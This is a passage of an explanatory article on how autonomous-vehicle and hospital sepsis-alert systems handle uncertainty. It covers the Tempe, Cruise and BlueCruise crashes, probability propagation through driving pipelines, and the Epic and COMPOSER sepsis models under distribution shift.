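The re-run is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash. It is weaker evidence for keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes, because the new software got the label right. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, adds that the September version also included other changes, so the re-run cannot show how much each one contributed. A more direct test would have been to force the labels to keep changing and check whether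 the car still braked.

Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But at that point it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the Tempe car had been allowed to drive at 45 mph. A slower car needs less distance to stop and can wait longer for clearer evidence, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

### A car that misjudged its own collision

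On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate the technical causes, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before it hit her. The taxi made its most damaging errors after the collision, when it misjudged its own situation.

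The taxi classified the frontal impact as a side collision. Carrier Management (2024) reports that this led it to move on instead of making an emergency stop where it was. It travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman underneath, while trying to pull over to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that it had also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

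Before the impact, the software was tracking a person directly in front of the taxi. If it had kept her last position, it could have considered that she might be under the taxi, because it would have had no evidence that she had moved away. Suppose dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane. To minimize expected harm, the taxi should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in a thousand. The single label "side impact" cannot represent that chance.

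### Stationary cars and false alarms since 2024

The concern about false alarms that led to Uber's delay also shaped BlueCruise, a system that Ford sells to the public. BlueCruise steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

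Above 65 mph, the cars' adaptive cruise control did not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had previously registered it as moving. Ford told investigators that it chose this rule because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for no reason could endanger the traffic behind. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the same restriction but puts the threshold at 62 mph.

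Emergency braking was a separate function that required high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. These cars therefore did calculate a confidence level, but a hazard below the threshold did not trigger emergency braking. Easing off the accelerator at moderate confidence would do less harm than a false emergency stop, although a car that slowed for every bridge would soon annoy its driver and the drivers behind.

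As in Tempe, the probable causes concerned the drivers. One driver was distracted, and the other was impaired and probably using a phone. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

In March 2026, NHTSA described a related problem with Tesla's FSD driving system in glare and other conditions that impair its cameras. In some crashes, the system did not detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver in time. In each of those crashes, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA was still investigating in July, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

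## A proposal to pass probabilities through every stage of a self-driving car

In the Tempe crash, one part of the software labelled the woman and another predicted her path from that label, without any information about how uncertain the label was. The year before, McAllister, Gal and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that passing on results without their uncertainty was a general weakness of self-driving cars. Their example was a fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and its planning software acted on the mistake.

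The proposal divides driving software into three stages. Perception works out what is around the car, prediction estimates where everything will go next, and decision chooses a path and turns it into steering and braking. Each stage would accept probability distributions from the stage before it and pass distributions on to the next. The car eventually has to settle on one steering angle, but until then it can consider several possible versions of the scene. More accurate components would help too, but errors that are tolerable in one component can still combine with errors in others to cause a disaster.

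### The oncoming car at the intersection

In the proposal's main example, a self-driving car is about to cross an intersection when an oncoming car is going to turn across its path. The perception component detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction component has no information that points to a turn. If it passes on probabilities, the best guess may still be wrong, but the later stages can account for that possibility.

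The paper gives no numerical example, but invented numbers can show how passing on a probability instead of a label changes what the car does. Suppose perception gives a 30% chance that the oncoming car is signalling. Cars that signal turn 90% of the time, and cars that don't signal turn 5% of the time. If perception passes on only the label "not signalling", the prediction component calculates a 5% chance of a turn. If perception passes on the probability, the prediction component calculates 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, which is 30.5%. Suppose also that failing to brake for a turning car is nine times as bad as braking for nothing, so the car should brake when the chance of a turn is above 10%. The car then brakes if the prediction component receives the probability but drives on if it receives the label, even though the cameras and the best guess are the same in both cases.

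The chance of a turn reaches 10% when the indicator has only about a 6% chance of being on. The car should therefore brake even if perception assigns a 90% probability to the indicator being off.

Passing on the 30% lets the decision component apply whichever threshold suits the situation. Having perception output "signalling" whenever the chance is above 6% might be simpler and would give the same result here, but the right cut-off depends on what the car is about to do. If a lorry is close behind, sudden braking is more dangerous and the braking threshold might rise to 20%. The cut-off for the indicator would then have to rise to about 18%.

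The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about whether an object exists and where it is. McAllister and colleagues suggest a map of the road in which each object's contribution is weighted by the probability that it exists and blurred according to the uncertainty in its position. The decision component can also reduce the uncertainty, for example by moving the car to get a better view.

But probabilities spread out quickly over time. A map like this could show some chance of a vehicle on every part of the road three to ten seconds ahead, and a very cautious car would never move. McAllister and colleagues attribute this partly to predicting other road users' movements as if they ignored the car. They propose predicting other drivers' reactions together with the car's own choices, since an oncoming driver may wait if the car keeps going.

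### Getting probabilities from a neural network

The last step of a neural network that classifies images, called softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they look like probabilities. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains why these numbers are a poor measure of confidence. Training fits a single function to the data, and that function may keep rising far from the data, so the softmax score can approach 100% for an input unlike anything in the training set.

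A Bayesian neural network deals with this by combining the predictions of many possible functions. An ordinary network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Many other combinations of weights would fit the same data about as well, so a Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of all the plausible combinations. Where these predictions disagree, epistemic uncertainty is high. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a large network, so every practical method approximates it.

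One approximation, variational inference, replaces the true distribution with a simpler one, such as a separate bell curve for each weight. According to Gal and Ghahramani, this doubles the number of parameters and slows training. Treating the weights as independent can also make the estimated uncertainty too small.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a far more exact method, and its samples would match the true distribution if it ran for long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran it on hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, but even that may not have been enough. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that the accuracy of separate runs differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image, which suggests that each run had explored a different region of the possible weights.

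Dropout sampling is much easier to set up. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally stop using it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, with different units missing each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani prove that this is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and it works on any network already trained with dropout.

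Monte Carlo dropout is slow because it runs the network many times on each image. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) used 50 runs per image. One run took 150 milliseconds on their graphics card, and memory limits often made 50 runs take 50 times as long. That is 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 150 metres. Networks that use dropout only in their last few layers are much faster to sample, because the earlier layers need to run only once.

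The spread also depends on choices that have little to do with the data. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) notes that the share of units left active, which controls the spread, is arbitrary. It also notes that the method always produces a distribution with several peaks, even when the true distribution has only one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, found that the estimates were unstable when the dropout rate, training length or network size changed.

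Ensembles avoid the arbitrary dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train five networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their predictions. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates matched or beat those from dropout. Training and running an ensemble takes about five times as much computation as a single network, although the five can run in parallel. Five networks are a small sample of all the plausible ones, and since they share a design and a training set, they may also make the same mistakes.

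McAllister and colleagues preferred Bayesian methods, partly because they doubted that a pipeline could meaningfully combine the uncertainties from ensembles. This doubt looks overstated, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat an ensemble's five predictions as an equally weighted mixture, which is an ordinary probability distribution that a later stage could accept like any other.

None of this repeated running is necessary for aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal give the network a second output, for the variance (the average squared error) that it should expect on a particular input. During training, the penalty for each prediction is

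error² ÷ (2 × predicted variance) + ½ × log(predicted variance).

A large predicted variance shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the network can't reduce its penalty by predicting a huge variance for every image. If its squared error on foggy images averages 9, the penalty is lowest when it predicts a variance of 9 for them. Nobody has to label the images with the correct uncertainty, and the extra computation is negligible. But the predicted variance comes from a single set of weights, so it may be just as wrong as the main prediction when the input is unfamiliar.

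### Splitting the variance

A network can combine both kinds of estimate. If it predicts a noise variance each time it runs, then

total variance ≈ average predicted noise variance + variance of the predictions between runs.

The predicted noise is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between runs is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an oncoming vehicle five times in each of two cases, an ordinary car in fog and a tractor towing a boat on a clear day. The figures below are invented.

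| | Car in fog | Tractor towing a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates (metres) | 39, 40, 40, 40, 41 | 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 |
| Average predicted noise variance | 9 | 1 |
| Variance between runs | 0.4 | 8 |
| Total variance | 9.4 | 9 |
| Standard deviation (metres) | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The average distance is 40 metres in both cases and the total uncertainty is almost the same, so the car should leave about the same margin. The source of the uncertainty matters later, when engineers decide what to improve. The first case needs a better sensor for fog, such as radar, while more pictures of tractors towing boats would probably fix the second.

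Kendall and Gal tested the split by training a network to estimate distances from photographs, using all, half and a quarter of a dataset. As the data shrank, the epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.38 and then to 7.73, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. The epistemic variance also rose on photographs from an unrelated dataset, although the 2023 tutorial found that dropout consistently had difficulty detecting unfamiliar inputs.

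The fully trained network had a lower epistemic variance on the unrelated photographs (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar ones (7.73). An engineer therefore can't set a variance threshold for "unfamiliar" on one network and use it for another.

### Errors that occur together

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if they already account for how errors are related. Suppose for simplicity that an oncoming car turns exactly when it is both signalling and in the turning lane, and perception gives each a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of a turn is 4%, and a self-driving car that brakes only when that chance exceeds 10% will not brake. But if low sun is hiding both clues, they are likely to be true or false together, and the chance of a turn could be as high as 20%.

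Repeated observations have the same problem. If glare hides the indicator in ten frames of video, those frames amount to one observation, but software that treats them as ten independent observations will become almost certain that the indicator is off.

McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods can underestimate variance by assuming too much independence, and they describe the build-up of approximation errors across a pipeline as an open problem. One of their suggestions, having perception pass on a set of samples, partly addresses this. If each sample describes a complete scene, the same samples can be wrong about both the indicator and the lane. The prediction component can then simulate each scene forward in time without multiplying separate probabilities. This works only if the perception network has learned that glare affects both clues, and processing many scenes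 may take too long for a moving car.

### Probabilities that are too confident

The intersection example also depends on the 30% being roughly right. If the perception stage outputs a 3% chance of a signal when 30% would be accurate, the calculated chance of a turn is 7.6% and the car drives on. An overconfident probability is then no better than the wrong label. McAllister and colleagues therefore want engineers to check the calibration of the intermediate stages as well as how well the finished car drives.

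In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, including McAllister, (2026) measured how much the quality of these probabilities matters. They tested the same planner with two prediction networks of nearly identical design, only one of which took in a probability for each possible label of a road user, such as car or cyclist. In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, with plans reaching eight seconds ahead, the network given these probabilities achieved an overall driving score of 0.79, against 0.55 for the other. With three-second plans, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64.

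This is only indirect evidence for propagation, because the simulated traffic came without label probabilities. The better network therefore ran without the information that distinguished it, and its advantage must have come from training. A crude baseline that assumed every vehicle would keep its current velocity scored 0.72 over eight seconds, far above the 0.55. The comparison still gives good reason to care about the whole distribution. The better network's position errors over eight seconds were larger than its rival's, but the planner drove better with it because its probabilities fitted the actual paths more closely.

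Shah and colleagues then multiplied the predicted variances by various factors before passing them to the planner. The better network's variances were too large. Cutting them to a third raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77, though the gain is about the size of the measurement error. Cutting them to a quarter let the car make more progress, but reduced the average time to a possible collision from 3.2 seconds to 2.3. For the other network, no factor brought the score above 0.58, and the results followed no clear pattern. A single correction can help when a network always overestimates its variances by about the same amount, but it won't fix predictions that leave out a turn another car is about to make.

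### One network from camera to steering wheel

The proposal seems to assume a pipeline with separate stages. An end-to-end driving system instead trains all its parts together, sometimes as one network that turns camera images into steering commands. Such a system may never produce an explicit number for something like a 30% chance of signalling. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, criticise end-to-end systems because engineers can't inspect their safety margins.

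McAllister and colleagues favoured end-to-end training. A perception network trained by itself may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the vehicle directly ahead, and joint training teaches it which matters for driving. They proposed keeping readable outputs at each major stage, such as depth, motion and object types, and training the whole system on these as well as on driving. This also reduces the data needed. The system keeps its stages and their probabilities, but the network learns what else to pass between them.

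Another reply is to measure the uncertainty of the final command. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained a single Bayesian network to steer a simulated car from camera images. For each image, they sampled many sets of weights and counted the share whose steering angle was close to the selected one. The car slowed down and alerted the operator if this share was below 70%, and braked and signalled for the operator to take over if it was below 60%. It also slowed down when the share was high but another measure of uncertainty rose above a set level.

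When the researchers put an obstacle 40 metres ahead in unfamiliar conditions, the car never got through safely without these rules, but did in 90% of runs with them. In familiar conditions, the car with the rules drove safely and never asked for help. The researchers chose the thresholds after watching how the uncertainty rose in earlier simulated runs, so the car might do worse with a hazard they hadn't tried. Asking an operator to take over also works only if the operator is paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

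Michelmore and colleagues also describe a problem with using only the average of a distribution. If half the sampled networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average steering angle sends the car straight at it.

A separate roundabout test, run without the warning rules, compared three ways of approximating the distribution over weights. The dropout version was perfectly safe in the weather it had trained in but failed badly in rain. Its overall safety estimate was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with it. Variational inference reached 0.91 across all weathers, while the more exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached only 0.77 because its wide range of steering angles took the car out of its lane more often. A better estimate of uncertainty doesn't guarantee better driving if the car doesn't respond to that uncertainty.

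Recent end-to-end systems carry uncertainty through only some of their stages. *SUPER-AD* (2025) uses the uncertainty of its perception to score how safe each patch of road is to drive on, and judges each possible path by its least safe point. It reports far fewer failures such as leaving the road. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a map of risky areas to an existing system. It reports average collision rates of 0.33% and 0.08%, measured in two ways, the lowest of the methods it compared. Both designs restore an intermediate quantity that engineers can inspect, much as McAllister and colleagues had suggested.

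### The intersection tested in simulation

Xu and colleagues came close to testing the original example. A simulated car had to cross an intersection without traffic lights while another vehicle went straight, turned left or turned right. Their software estimated the probability of each option, forecast a path for each with a growing margin of error, and added the uncertainty in both vehicles' positions. If the chance of a collision was above 1%, the planner could use only the part of the lane that the other vehicle was not expected to enter.

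The car had no collisions in 100 trials. A planner that expected the other vehicle to continue straight at a constant speed collided in 36, almost all of them when the vehicle turned left. The safer car's true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the difference is far too large to be chance. It took 11.9 seconds on average to cross, while the other planner took 7.7 when it got across safely. The complete calculation took 12.7 milliseconds, about 6 more than simplified versions of the same software. Passing probabilities between stages can therefore add little computing time, but the probabilities here came from conventional tracking equations applied to noisy position measurements. Getting them from a large neural network that reads camera images would take more computation.

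A third planner used the same forecasts and the same probabilities for the other vehicle's intentions, but still collided in 10 trials. It required a safe distance at every future moment, and as the uncertainty grew, that distance became wider than the lane. In 14% of its planning cycles, it found no permissible path and repeated its last workable command, which sometimes led to a collision. In other trials it froze. This system passed probabilities through every stage, but its planner had no good way to act when the uncertainty was large.

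The researchers removed each kind of uncertainty in turn to see which ones mattered. The collision rate rose to 29% without the estimate of intention, to 9% without the detailed forecasts and to 5% when the software treated position measurements as nearly perfect. The 29% figure overstates the value of probabilities, because that version picked an intention at random and treated it as certain. A fairer comparison would have treated the most likely intention as certain.

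The full system does something similar at the end. It plans around the other vehicle's most likely intention instead of weighing all three, because a weighted average can understate the risk from an unlikely but dangerous manoeuvre. But ignoring that manoeuvre can understate the risk even more. In the earlier example, where the chance of a turn was 30.5%, the planner would assume the car was going straight, as it did with the hard label. Xu and colleagues rely on a safeguard that widens the margin around the vehicle's estimated position when two intentions are almost equally likely, which makes the planner more careful. Planning for the most dangerous intention above some small probability would protect against the turn more directly, though the car would wait more often.

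The software was also tested on small wheeled robots in an area three metres across. In one run, the other robot zigzagged in a way that matched none of the three intentions. The estimated intention kept switching, much as the labels had in Tempe, but this kept the estimated risk high, so the robot waited until it was safe to cross.

It is harder to find out how cars on public roads handle uncertainty. Shah and colleagues write that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive, but the two papers they cite are from 2019 and 2022, so their claim may not describe the newest fleets. The Fords in the BlueCruise crashes calculated a confidence level, but reduced it to a yes or no for emergency braking.

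## Two hospital sepsis alarms and the arrival of unfamiliar patients

A self-driving car may face an unfamiliar situation for only a few seconds, but hospitals faced one for months starting in the spring of 2020. COVID-19 patients filled the wards, and software trained on earlier patients kept scoring the new ones by the same rules.

Some of that software monitors patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sepsis affects 1.7 million adults in the United States each year and kills about 270,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Treatment works best when it starts early, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use a program that reads each patient's electronic record and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

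The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used of these alarms, is part of the hospital record software made by Epic Systems. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score reflects the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, and the university's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6. Under the expected-cost rule, a 6% threshold makes sense if missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a false alert and about 6% of patients with a score of 6 develop sepsis.

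### Michigan switches off its alarm

The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were receiving more than they could handle. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to distribution shift. Fever had been useful evidence of bacterial sepsis, but COVID-19 also causes fever, so the relationship between temperature and bacterial sepsis changed. The model was a formula with fixed weights, so it gave each sign the same weight as before.

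The score already expressed uncertainty explicitly, since a 6 means that sepsis is unlikely but possible. But it covered only uncertainty about one patient, on the assumption that symptoms still predicted sepsis as they had in the training data. The software had no way to report that this assumption might be wrong, so the nurses had to spot the problem themselves.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether other hospitals had the same experience. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

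Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and sent many of their healthier patients home. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts, and the share would have risen to 14% without any change in the model's accuracy. But removing healthy patients can't increase the total number of alerts, so the other 410 must have come from new patients or from patients who had got worse.

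Many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues caution that a sicker mix of patients can explain the higher share, and they did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that many hospitals' sepsis routines are designed for bacterial infections. Staff could therefore respond wrongly to an alert that correctly identified a patient in danger.

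### The alarm's accuracy before the pandemic

The model also had problems before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital, all of which began by October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it alerted on 6,971 stays (18% of the total). About 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff had to check eight flagged patients to find one case.

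The study also measured how well the scores ranked patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that nurses and attending physicians would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and might otherwise have been missed. Epic also told Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated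 the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two earlier studies.

The argument about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Rescaling the scores for local patients would not have changed the AUC either, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Finding the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each one.

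Epic's point about the definition is stronger. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US health agencies and ignored scores produced after treatment started. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study and chaired the committee that switched the model off, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. But an alert is of little use to a nurse once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, which favours Michigan's way of counting.

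The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured performance considerably. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 visits, using the same scores from the second version of Epic's model. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

### Differences between hospitals and slow changes

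Distribution shift in hospitals usually has less dramatic causes than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a new set of diagnostic codes, and a merger between an urban hospital and rural clinics. Financial incentives can also cause it. US hospitals recorded more sepsis when they could earn more for treating it than for treating other conditions.

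Even slow changes can make a model less accurate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in the period it was trained on, a change that nurses on one ward would be unlikely to notice.

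Patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Its AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

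Epic's second version, released in 2022, deals with this by training on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. Catching 60% of septic patients required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

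Local training helps with differences between hospitals, but it can't prepare a model for a disease that appears after training ends. The second version includes one simple form of abstention. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. The rule checks only for a missing blood count, so a patient who has had the test but is unusual in some other way still gets a score.

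### COMPOSER's three modules

Researchers at the University of California San Diego designed a sepsis alarm called COMPOSER to output a risk score between 0 and 1 every hour, or the label "indeterminate" when a patient's record looks too unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested it on 515,720 patients in the emergency departments and intensive care units of two US health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021).

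The first module discounts old measurements. It multiplies each one by

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α²t/24))),

where t is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the network learns separately for each kind of measurement. A fresh result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, its value at the start of training, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. The software has already rescaled every measurement so that the average is zero, so a lower weight moves an old result towards the average. The module then compresses the whole record into 40 numbers.

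The discount lets the network use the age of a result without learning directly from how often staff order tests. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so the frequency would help predict sepsis in the hospital that supplied the training data. But other hospitals have different testing routines, so the same frequency could be misleading there.

The second module compares the 40 numbers with stored examples to determine whether the patient is familiar enough. If so, the third module, another small neural network, calculates the risk of sepsis. If not, COMPOSER outputs "indeterminate" for that hour.

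### The conformal test

The second module uses conformal prediction. It gives each case a strangeness score, which is higher the less the case resembles the stored examples. COMPOSER treats the 40 numbers as the direction of an arrow and measures how closely it lines up with the arrows of the stored cases. The standard test then compares the new case's score with the scores of n stored cases and calculates

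p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as large as the new one) ÷ (n + 1).

It rejects the new case if p is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose there are 99 stored cases. If four of them are at least as strange as the new patient, p is (1 + 4) ÷ 100, or 5%, and the test rejects the patient. If five are at least as strange, p is 6% and the patient passes. The test therefore rejects a patient who is among the five strangest of the 100.

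If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, they are equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. Their chance of being among the strangest five is 5%, or less if there are ties. On average, the test therefore rejects no more than 5% of familiar patients. This holds whatever the data look like and however poor the strangeness score is.

The test is not guaranteed to catch unfamiliar patients. A random strangeness score would also reject only 5% of familiar patients, but it would reject only 5% of unfamiliar ones. The number of unfamiliar patients the test catches depends entirely on whether the score ranks them as stranger than familiar ones.

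COVID-19 could have exposed this weakness. Hospitals often see patients with a fever and a fast pulse, and the virus changed what those signs meant more than how they looked in the record. Because the test examines only the record, it could have passed such a patient and let the third module apply an outdated rule. COMPOSER's 2021 results can't show whether this would have happened, because the data end in February 2020, just before the first wave. Researchers can test this kind of failure more directly in laboratory experiments, where they can choose the unfamiliar data themselves.

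Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers, which robot planners use to decide when to ask for help.

### How many patients COMPOSER rejected

Across more than six million hourly predictions, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the non-septic hours and 8% of the septic ones "indeterminate". It gave this label to 25% to 28% of the non-septic hours in intensive care and 14% to 16% of those in emergency departments.

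These rates are far above the 5% level that Shashikumar and colleagues had chosen. COMPOSER stores one set of septic examples and one of non-septic examples, and it accepts a patient who passes against either set, which should make rejections rarer still. Its formula also omits the two added 1s, but this makes almost no difference when there are many stored cases.

The likely reason is how the researchers chose the stored examples. Instead of taking a random sample, they searched for the limits on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, with extra weight on not missing sepsis, and kept the training examples within those limits. COMPOSER therefore compares each new patient with well-documented patients whose risk it had predicted well. An ordinary patient with several missing tests can fail this comparison, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies. This may be a sensible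 choice for a hospital, since a score based on little data is less reliable, but "indeterminate" often means that the patient's record lacks data, not that the patient is of a new kind.

COMPOSER tries again an hour after rejecting a septic patient, when new test results may have arrived, so a single rejection matters less than it may seem. In the median patient group, it rejected every relevant hour for only 1.1% of the septic patients.

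The "indeterminate" label could be useful when data are missing. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how an alarm may report a low risk because nobody has ordered the tests that would reveal sepsis. The doctor then feels reassured and delays the tests, so the score stays low. The label avoids this false reassurance, but only if somebody sees it and orders the tests.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score, since neither sets off an alarm. They suggest splitting the indeterminate label by cause, so that a patient with missing data might get further laboratory tests. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and reviewing the model when that share changes. At Michigan, a rise in the share might have been a warning besides the nurses' complaints,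 if the COVID-19 patients' records had been unusual enough to be labelled indeterminate.

### Why the false alarms fell

COMPOSER produced far fewer false alarms than most of its competitors. The table converts the published rates into false alarms per hour in a unit with 20 beds. The first two rows compare COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network at the health system that supplied no training data. The other two compare COMPOSER with Epic's first model at the health system where COMPOSER was trained.

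| Unit | COMPOSER | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, ordinary network | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Emergency department, ordinary network | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Intensive care, Epic model | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Emergency department, Epic model | 0.9 | 1.0 |

COMPOSER reduced false alarms by 85% and 78% compared with the ordinary network, but these figures do not isolate the effect of the conformal module. COMPOSER rejected about a fifth of the non-septic hours, which would have removed only a fifth of the false alarms if they had been spread evenly. The conformal module could explain the whole reduction only if most of the false alarms fell within the rejected hours. This is possible, since unfamiliar patients may trigger more false alarms, but the ordinary network also had a different design and lacked COMPOSER's way of discounting old results. A fair test would compare COMPOSER with the same system with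 the conformal module switched off.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rose only from 23.0% to 24.3% in the intensive care comparison. If both systems had caught the same number of cases, cutting false alarms by 85% would have raised precision to about 67%. The two measures probably count alarms differently, so the 85% may overstate how much the system would reduce alarms on the ward.

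The comparison with Epic's model was also mixed. In the emergency department, the two models raised nearly the same number of false alarms, and Epic's alarms were correct more often, 35.9% of the time against 20.8% for COMPOSER's. COMPOSER's alarms came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics, against 0.6 hours for Epic's. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 in this study, far above the 0.63 at Michigan, which again shows how much measured performance depends on the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the way of counting.

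### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

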